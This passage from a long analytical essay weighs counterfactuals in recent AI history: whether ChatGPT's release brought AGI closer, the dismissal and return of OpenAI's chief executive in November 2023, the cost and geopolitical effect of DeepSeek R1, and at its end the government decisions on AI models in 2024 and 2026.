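Another participant pointed out that independent effects do not add up in this way, because some raise investment while others lower it. Their variances add instead. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of about $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each with a standard deviation of $10 billion, would produce that much variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². So a single product could plausibly have added $10 billion to investment without being the main cause of the boom.

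The dispute shrank when Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly into advanced AI than the average dollar did, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer.

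Both men offered these figures as guesses, but even Habryka's higher one is under four months. Their more serious disagreement is about the unlikely case in which the race changed fundamentally, and an average doesn't show that disagreement.

A related argument is about how many companies could have made a product as good as ChatGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought other methods, such as training on examples of good dialogue, would have produced nearly the same product. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said no other laboratory working on capabilities had set up such training except Anthropic,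 which he did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The available comparisons are weak. Days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released a model for developers that had been trained with RLHF. It caused no comparable stir, which fits Christiano's view that the chat format and free access mattered more, but a few days is a very short test. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, known as Sydney, which he thought too badly behaved to sell. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If Habryka is right, fewer rivals could have taken OpenAI's place in late 2022, which makes the second counterfactual less realistic.

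### The technical direction of the field

Researchers in natural language processing, which develops ways for computers to handle human language, remember the release as an upheaval. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, people asked one another what was left to work on. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, dismissed some of its researchers, and a manager advised Nazneen Rajani to choose between building large models and training them to follow instructions. At the same conference a year later, most of the work presented was about prompting and testing language models.

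But the companies leading the field had chosen this direction well before ChatGPT. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the company's BERT model broke records on language tests the following year. Sam Bowman, who checked results submitted to a leaderboard at the time, noticed that the gains came increasingly from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. GPT-3 was over 100 times as large as its predecessor. Bender recalls that Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, described colleagues there pushing for a bigger model because OpenAI's was bigger.

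GPT-4 also existed before the public had seen ChatGPT. If OpenAI had postponed the release, its researchers would have kept working on the same kind of model, and so would Google's. University researchers would have had a few more months to work on their old projects before GPT-4 or a rival's chatbot made many of those projects pointless.

ChatGPT's users may also have influenced which tasks companies tuned their models for. Turley and Chen say user feedback has become an important way to improve the models, and Cybernetic Forests notes that companies tune models for what people already use them for. A different first product, such as a search feature or a writing tool, might have led companies to tune their models for different tasks. This effect seems fairly small, because LaMDA was also a chatbot and rivals would probably have ended up competing on conversation anyway.

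### Is the course of AI inevitable?

Sociologists have reason to doubt that any single release matters much, because people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 examples, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, and remarked that scholars had repeatedly and independently discovered multiple discovery itself. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Convergence* (2010) that this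 would mean that if history started again, people would make much the same inventions in much the same order.

Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of examples show only that independent discovery can happen, not how common it is, because nobody compiling them counted the ideas that one person had alone. Potter reports that Clancy reviewed attempts to measure the rate and arrived at about 2% to 3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries. Clancy put the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years at perhaps 8%. However, the law professor Mark Lemley finds in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

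Both findings can be true. Most ideas interest few people, so nobody else is likely to have them soon, while important and profitable ones attract many competitors. Merton's conditions make the same distinction. Conversational AI was clearly in the second group in 2022, since several well-funded companies had the tools and were already working on it. However, their efforts were less independent than the classic cases of simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work, whereas Anthropic's founders had gained their expertise at OpenAI.

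In October 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, applied this argument to AI as a whole in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers may delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. They cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between the Spanish and Aztec civilisations, which had developed separately for over 10,000 years but both had cities on street grids, tax bureaucracies and professional armies. They argue that societies can give up a technology only when a good substitute exists, as with nuclear power, or when its advantages would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning. They say AI's advantages are too large and will arrive too quickly for anyone to refuse.

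Barnett and colleagues point out that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This supports the claim that companies build models soon after the necessary computing power becomes available. It is weaker evidence of when a company will release a model to the public, which is what OpenAI had to decide in November 2022. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can delay a technology, so their argument is compatible with the release having had a large effect on the date.

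Drago, whose company, Workshop Labs, has a stake in AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, disputes the historical evidence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He also objects that the theory cannot be proved wrong, because if people do not develop a technology, the theory's supporters can always say that the technology offered no decisive advantage.

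The wheel in Mexico is a good example of a technology that people had but did not use widely, like OpenAI's model behind ChatGPT before November 2022. But OpenAI had several rivals, whereas no neighbouring power was about to introduce carts to Mexico. Drago's complaint about testability is stronger. A prediction that something will happen eventually does not help a government plan for the next three years, and a delay of even one year can decide whether a law or a safety method is ready in time.

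Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society have a strong incentive to develop it first, and that this competition speeds up the development they expected. OpenAI began partly in this way. At a dinner in July 2015, Altman, Elon Musk and others discussed starting a laboratory because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would build general AI first and monopolise it.

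### An alternative history without the founders

One alternative history posted online departs from real events long before November 2022. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody prominent worries about superintelligent machines. Cloud companies quietly introduce language models as another business service. Investment grows slowly, and the models reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, only around 2025. Chips are better by then, so progress is faster afterwards, and by 2028 this world has mostly caught up with forecasts made in the real one. Companies treat failures as faults to patch, and start to take safety seriously when it is probably too late.

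The story is meant to show that founders have a lasting influence on the companies they start. Its author contrasts AI companies that began with a concern for safety with those that did not, and argues that removing the founders would not have given people more time to make AI safe.

Readers replied that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same. One guessed that without the early writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, progress would have been six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less work on safety. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, everyone had heard of the chess computer Deep Blue, and engineers would have wanted better chatbots anyway. The author answered that a usable technology can stagnate when nobody is excited about it, as solar power did in the 1970s and 1980s.

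This counterfactual changes many things at once. It removes several companies and dozens of people's beliefs, and it also has the Dutch company ASML license its chip-making technology to other firms, which speeds up the later growth. A reader therefore cannot separate the effects of the missing founders from those of the extra chips. The author concedes that it is a story and not evidence. Even so, both sides expect that without the founders, language models would still arrive and safety would get less attention. They disagree mainly about how long the delay would be and how much the attention to safety matters.

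### What depended on the release

Without the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI research would have taken the same technical direction, only later. The delay would have affected mostly university researchers, since the large companies were already committed to that direction. Total investment would probably also have reached the same level later, and even Habryka put that delay at a few months. Public attention would have arrived later too, perhaps by a few months, or perhaps by more than a year if OpenAI had kept selling its models only to developers. These three judgments rest on the fact that several organisations were close to the same result.

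The same fact does not determine who benefits. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company in court. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the legal battle cost millions of dollars before Bell won in 1879. Similarly, a different first release could have given another company the users, the famous name and much of the new capital, so in this respect both public attention and investment were contingent in kind.

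Capoccia and Kelemen's formula makes the contrast clearer, although the probabilities here are only illustrative. If the juncture is the ten days between decision and launch, and its impact has lasted the four years since, the time part of the formula is ln 146, or about 5, almost the same as in their German example. If there was already a 90% chance that some chatbot would reach a mass audience by the end of 2024, and the release made it certain, the probability part is 0.1 and the score about 0.5. If the release also raised OpenAI's chance of having the most popular chatbot from 30% to 90%, the probability part for that outcome is about 0.54 and the score about 2.7, more than five times as high.

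The second probability arguably rose over several months rather than at the moment of release, because Google could still have used its billions of search users to catch up. Kahn raised a similar possibility in January 2023, comparing ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, the program that introduced most people to the web in 1994 and soon lost its market. ChatGPT has not lost its market in its first four years, but OpenAI's lead depended on both the launch and what its leaders and rivals did afterwards.

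## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, four of its directors voted in secret to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave the public a vague explanation and took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Outsiders could not have forecast the dismissal, but they could follow the struggle over his return almost hour by hour. The directors' motives remained unclear until 2025 and 2026, when several of them testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder.

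### From the vote to the return

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman spent part of that day on stage at an Asia-Pacific business summit in San Francisco.

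OpenAI's board dismissed Altman by video call on Friday 17 November, without Brockman, its chair. The board said in its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft got only one minute's warning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023). Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures by evening.

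Over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return. Murati planned to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then announced a new research team under Altman and said it was ready to hire everyone at OpenAI.

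On Monday morning more than 500 employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 97% of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and told the court in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

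### What outsiders could have known

Forecasting markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, recorded what outsiders expected. On Manifold, where users bet play money, a market on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024 had been open since September. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), by Scott Alexander, noted that its price held steady until the day of the dismissal and then collapsed. The price gave no sign beforehand that anyone who knew of the plan was betting. Users' comments on Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* put the price at about 11% near its low, and it later recovered to 93%.

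Polymarket, where traders bet real money, offered contracts on Altman's return only after his dismissal. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported that the price rose from 10% to 55% within 24 hours, a day before the agreement. A single outcome cannot show that 10% was a bad estimate, but by then traders had plenty of evidence, including Microsoft's offer and a letter whose signatures anyone could count.

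Some of the conditions for the dismissal were public beforehand. OpenAI's published structure gave the board the power to dismiss the chief executive, and a journalist recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that he had once asked Toner about that power. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Three directors had left within the past year.

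Those departures turned out to matter most. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly to him. The four directors who signed were a majority on a board of six, but would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine. An outsider could have counted the votes but would also have needed to know that the chief scientist wanted Altman out. Even the vote count was uncertain, because one of the departed directors, Shivon Zilis, had her own doubts about Altman's candour. She testified that a proposed energy deal with a company in which Altman had a stake gave her a bad feeling (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Zilis has four children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness.

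### Why a secret decision leaves few signs

Outsiders can see the permits, power lines and years of construction that a new data centre needs. The directors needed only four signatures to dismiss Altman, and they had a strong reason to hide their plan. Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct in a disappearing email. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. A credible public forecast of the dismissal would probably have prevented it.

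When people are hiding a plan, an observer can learn very little from the absence of warning signs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a board is secretly planning to dismiss its chief executive, and that one in ten such plans leaks. Hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 1.8%. By contrast, if there is a 2% chance that a company is building a giant data centre, and outsiders would notice 95% of such projects, hearing nothing lowers the probability to 0.1%.

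Events that depend on a public process are easier to forecast. In May 2026, while Musk was asking a court to remove Altman, Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* showed Polymarket traders giving about a 22% chance that Altman would leave by the end of the year. Little money was at stake, so the figure is rough, but the traders at least knew that a jury was hearing the case.

Secrecy also weakened the directors after the vote, because they could not prepare the staff or Microsoft without risking a leak. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Even a forecaster who could not have predicted the decision could have asked on Friday evening whose cooperation the directors needed and whether they had secured it.

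### Three small changes to the story

If the directors had published their reasons on Friday, employees could have weighed them against their loyalty to Altman. Employees did object in their letter to how the board had handled the dismissal. But much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he had not checked it with the other people it concerned. Altman would have denied the accusations, and everyone would have looked to Murati to confirm or deny them.

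Murati did not back the directors. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize that ...". Publishing the reasons without Murati's support might have delayed Altman's return by days or weeks, but probably would not have prevented it.

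If Microsoft had made no offer, the staff's threat would have been weaker, because no single employer would have been ready to take them all. One former employee told the jury that she signed only because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Still, Brockman and others had resigned before the offer, Murati worried about losing researchers to Google and Musk, and Altman could have started a new company, so the standoff would probably have lasted longer and ended the same way. Some such offer was also likely, because Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI.

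The result would most clearly have been different if the staff had not united, since their threat to leave would have left the directors with almost no company to run. But hundreds of people would have had to act differently, so a smaller change must explain why they did. The most plausible one is that the directors gave their reasons for dismissing Altman and Murati confirmed them, which she could have done because the directors had just put her in charge. The staff might then have split, with some following Altman and others staying.

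Such a split could have lasted for years, as the earlier one that produced Anthropic has. Altman would probably have led another rival, and OpenAI would have lost some of its head start. The overall pace of AI research would have changed less, as with the release of ChatGPT. The merger with Anthropic would have changed the industry more than any of these alternatives, but it was less likely, given Anthropic's doubts and the staff's probable reaction.

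The crisis nearly changed who runs OpenAI, but Altman was still chief executive in 2026. It had a clearer effect on the board. Three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats, and Sutskever left the company in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit structure in October 2025. The crisis may not have caused this either. Alexander suggested in December 2023 that Altman might have taken control of the board and removed the nonprofit element even if the directors had not acted.

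### Retrodiction

Anyone who guessed at the directors' motives in 2023 was making a claim about the past before the evidence was available. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, call such a claim a retrodiction and argue that historians should make retrodictions explicitly and test them. Unlike a counterfactual, a retrodiction is about what did happen, so evidence from a newly opened archive can prove it wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the word slightly differently, for asking an AI system about events after a chosen past date, where leaked knowledge is again a problem.

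Gill and colleagues propose four methods:

1. Historians add specific predictions about unseen evidence to their articles, with a level of confidence for each. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something similar for Soviet decisions at the end of the Cold War, before more of the archives opened.
2. They publish a report of their predictions before visiting an archive or interviewing witnesses.
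3. They find predictions in other people's published work and check them against evidence that has appeared since.
4. They hold retrodiction tournaments. The organisers collect newly released documents, describe the context to the participants, and ask them to predict what the documents show.

Only the tournaments can easily produce enough answers to compare people or methods. The first method tests nothing until someone follows it up, and in the third the original claims are often so vague that people can defend them whatever turns up. All four depend on evidence coming to light, and some records no longer exist or never did. There is also little reason to expect high scores. When researchers asked social scientists to forecast trends such as depression and political polarisation in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, the social scientists did no better than ordinary Americans. Nobody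 yet knows whether the habits that help forecasters, such as revising estimates often, also help people predict the past. Researchers on a project also called *Predicting the Past* plan to test up to 300 retrodictions.

### What people claimed in 2023 and what came out later

The OpenAI crisis suits the third method, because people published many explanations in 2023 and witnesses have since testified. One popular explanation was a clash between profit and safety. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* quotes the journalist Kara Swisher, who heard from sources that OpenAI's product event on 6 November had been an "inflection moment" at which Altman pushed too far. The event cannot have been the original cause, because Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". But safety played some part. Field lists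 OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects on which Altman had allegedly misled people, and Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help the goal of safe AGI.

Others suspected that a frightening discovery had led to the dismissal. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board of a breakthrough, a model called Q*, and Musk asked publicly what had scared Sutskever so much. Traders on the prediction market Manifold judged in 2023 that Q* had nothing to do with the dismissal, and Toner, Sutskever and Murati later all gave other reasons under oath.

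The traders' favourite explanation was that Altman had tried to force Toner off the board. This was partly right, as Sutskever testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. But the complaints about Altman were much older and broader. Murati had written a list of criticisms of his management in September 2022, and Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The traders also doubted a rumour that the board had tried to merge OpenAI with another laboratory. Sutskever's testimony confirms that there were merger talks, although he did not know which side had approached the other first.

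The closest match came from someone with direct knowledge of the board's thinking, who told The Irish Times in 2023 that there was "no one big problem" and that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. But this was a leak, so it is not evidence of how well outsiders can infer motives.

The testimony is good evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence that they were right. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever, who still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Documents from the time, such as his memo and Murati's text messages, are more reliable about who knew what and when, because nobody wrote them with the trial in mind.

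The explanations offered in 2023 were also hard to test, and most came without a level of confidence. Manifold's first market on the reasons let users add their own answers, so it filled with near-duplicates such as dishonesty and manipulation. A later market offered a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers and apparently let its creator divide the credit among several causes.

In November 2023, a commentator could have made a better claim by predicting, with 80% confidence, that if the directors' internal file became public, most of its complaints would concern honesty and management, not a new model. Less than two years later, lawyers went through parts of Sutskever's memo with him. The titles of the sections they discussed, such as "Pitting People Against Each Other", would have supported the claim. Historians of diplomacy often wait decades for such documents, but AI companies are now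 in court often enough that a guess about a secret decision may be testable within a few years.

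## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025: a surprise that may not have been a turning point

OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret, so outsiders had little chance of forecasting it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek surprised investors even though it published its methods and costs. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value in one day.

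The release was probably not a turning point in the cost of AI, because costs had already been falling at roughly the rate that DeepSeek's figures implied. It was more plausibly a turning point in the competition between American and Chinese companies, although other Chinese developers were not far behind.

### The release and the market's reaction

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained the model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, rewarding correct final answers without prescribing how to reach them. During this training, an early version called R1-Zero improved its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added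 examples of clear reasoning and further training to produce R1. It released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

OpenAI had launched a similar reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but it showed users only the final answers, while R1 also showed its reasoning. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that showing the reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention. NBC DFW (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store.

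On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) linked the fall to doubts about companies' heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Fortune's Nusca (2025) called it the largest one-day loss for any company in American history.

Investors could have known most of this a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the cost of training V3 and mentioned that DeepSeek had used its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice in December.

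### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.576 million it reported for training V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all the hours went to the main training run, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated in the same report. It also leaves out the later training that turned V3 into R1, although Amodei thought that was probably very cheap.

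The number of hours is believable, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for the computing a model of V3's size needs and got about 2.5 million hours. But the cost of a final run is a poor measure of what a company must spend to build a model. For this reason, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, instead gives the elapsed time, which was 56 days on 1,024 chips. The Olmo team also had to run multiple experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning.

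Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. If the reports were right, V3's training run used about 4% of those chips. He guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. People who compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions spent in America were comparing one training run with whole companies' budgets.

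### Surprises and turning points

An event is a surprise if it differs from what people expected, and a turning point if it changes the course events would otherwise have taken. An aunt who has not seen her nephew for three years may be surprised by his height even though he has grown at a normal rate, but the doctor who measures him every year would not be. Conversely, a law can be a turning point even if everyone expected parliament to pass it.

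One way to find out whether DeepSeek's low cost was only a surprise is to compare it with the earlier trend, as Amodei did. Better algorithms, engineering and chips make it cheaper each year to train a model of a given ability, and he guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, in late January 2025, so he expected a comparable model to cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He judged DeepSeek's V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a model costing about an eighth as much as Sonnet would have been on trend.

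He said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted.

The conclusion depends on the fourfold rate. In 2020 a team led by Amodei estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. But that estimate leaves out better chips and engineering, and prices to customers had been falling faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, a roughly sixfold fall per year. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost.

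Among open-weight models, V3 does look like a jump. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on faster chips. Closed models had probably reached similar efficiency earlier without outsiders knowing. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million chip hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). This fits Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon show the same savings, though by then OpenAI could also have learned from DeepSeek's papers.

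R1's abilities were also close to the trend. Amodei thought it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and at that stage spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies with a good base model could therefore have caught up quickly.

The British government thinks more changed. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures for policymakers from the Government Office for Science, lists DeepSeek's release as part of a new geopolitical landscape. It adds that China has since become the leader in open-weight systems, "ending America's uncontested AI leadership".

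GO-Science's claim is compatible with Amodei's argument, because he was measuring costs and GO-Science was describing who leads. He agreed that it mattered geopolitically that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings. GO-Science's claim is also fairly modest, since one strong rival is enough to end uncontested leadership. The best American models were still some months ahead of the best Chinese ones in late 2026. GO-Science also doesn't estimate how much of the change was due to DeepSeek and how much to the Chinese companies that came after it.

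### The chip controls of October 2022

DeepSeek used H800 chips because of US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's best chip, the H100. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version that complied with the rules because its connections between chips were slower. The United States banned exports of the H800 too in October 2023, but Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped by then.

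Slow connections are a handicap because thousands of chips share the work of training and must keep exchanging results. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while they communicated. They also used less precise arithmetic, compressed the data the model keeps in memory, and designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

Two opposing accounts of these savings appeared on 29 January 2025. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei, who wanted stricter controls, argued that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was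 never money but bans on advanced chips. His remark shows that the controls hurt the company and gave its engineers a reason to economise, but not that the engineers would have been wasteful without them.

If the United States had not imposed the controls and DeepSeek had bought H100s, it would have had less need to work around slow connections. The other savings are useful on any chip, and DeepSeek had already tested two of the main ones in its previous model, V2. American companies, which could buy the best chips, were also looking for similar savings. So DeepSeek would probably have produced a cheap model anyway, and perhaps a stronger one. The controls may have contributed more to the surprise than to the savings, since many people had expected them to keep Chinese companies well behind.

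### Did anyone foresee the controls?

In August 2021, fourteen months before the controls, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. In the part about 2024, he described China and the United States as being in a "full-on chip battle" with tariffs and export controls. He added that it "isn't really slowing down overall hardware progress much".

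Kokotajlo was right about the kind of event and who would be involved, but the controls came about two years earlier than in his story. Collier (2026) credited him with seeing the conflict coming in an interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the date among his mistakes.

One sentence in a story is limited evidence that people could have forecast the policy. Kokotajlo attached no probability to it, and he expected events to diverge quickly from his account. He was also extending an existing trend, since by 2021 the United States had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and cut the telecoms company Huawei off from advanced chips. People still read his essay because so much of it came true, and they have forgotten less successful ones. Even this essay wrongly predicted that new factories would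 ease the chip shortage by 2024 and that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate territories. Still, a government or chip company that read it in 2021 could have considered how it would respond to controls without knowing what year they would arrive.

The essay also anticipated much of what surprised investors in January 2025. In its account of 2025, a model that "would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 now only costs ten million", and developers concentrate on making models run for longer before they answer. Kokotajlo later recalled that when he published the essay, people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it seemed about right. But he described Chinese chatbots as generally less advanced, and no Chinese company in the essay leads the world in open-weight models. Someone who had taken the essay seriously would have been much less surprised by R1's cost and method than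 by the fact that a Chinese company made it.

### What would have happened without R1

A surprise can become a turning point if people act on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some scenarios of AI's future for ignoring how people interpret events. His example is a financially sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Investors who believed AI no longer needed many chips could similarly have stopped funding data centres.

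Nvidia's shares were back at record highs by the summer of 2025, and spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to GO-Science. Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling because, in his experience, companies respond to cheaper training by training better models, not by spending less.

R1 had more effect on open-weight models. In a slightly different history, DeepSeek could have trained R1 but sold access to it without publishing the parameters, as OpenAI did with o1. V3 would still have been available to download, as would the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company. Other Chinese companies also had the means to compete. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, almost as many as DeepSeek used for V3. It also reports that MiniMax, a smaller company, spent only $530,000 on reinforcement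 learning for its M1 model, using 512 H800s for three weeks.

But ERNIE 4.5 and M1 came out after R1, so they are not independent evidence of what would have happened without it. MiniMax could read how DeepSeek had trained R1. Baidu had long argued for keeping models closed, but only weeks after R1's success it announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5. Without R1, Chinese companies would probably still have come to lead in open-weight models, since Alibaba was already committed to releasing them, but this might have taken longer and involved fewer companies, and DeepSeek would have been much less famous.

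R1's effect on American export policy is harder to identify, partly because people on both sides of the debate cited R1 in support of their position. The United States has since partly lifted its controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than the ones DeepSeek used for V3. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user alesziegler wrote that the usual arguments against this decision made no sense. Amodei argued that the most advanced AI would require millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. By his reasoning, the easing could matter far more than R1 did.

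China restricts exports of some AI technology too, but it began doing so before R1. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports.

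## Two government decisions: California's 2024 veto and the US withdrawal order of June 2026

The American controls that affected DeepSeek applied to chips, but two later decisions by American officials concerned AI models themselves. On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against disasters. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

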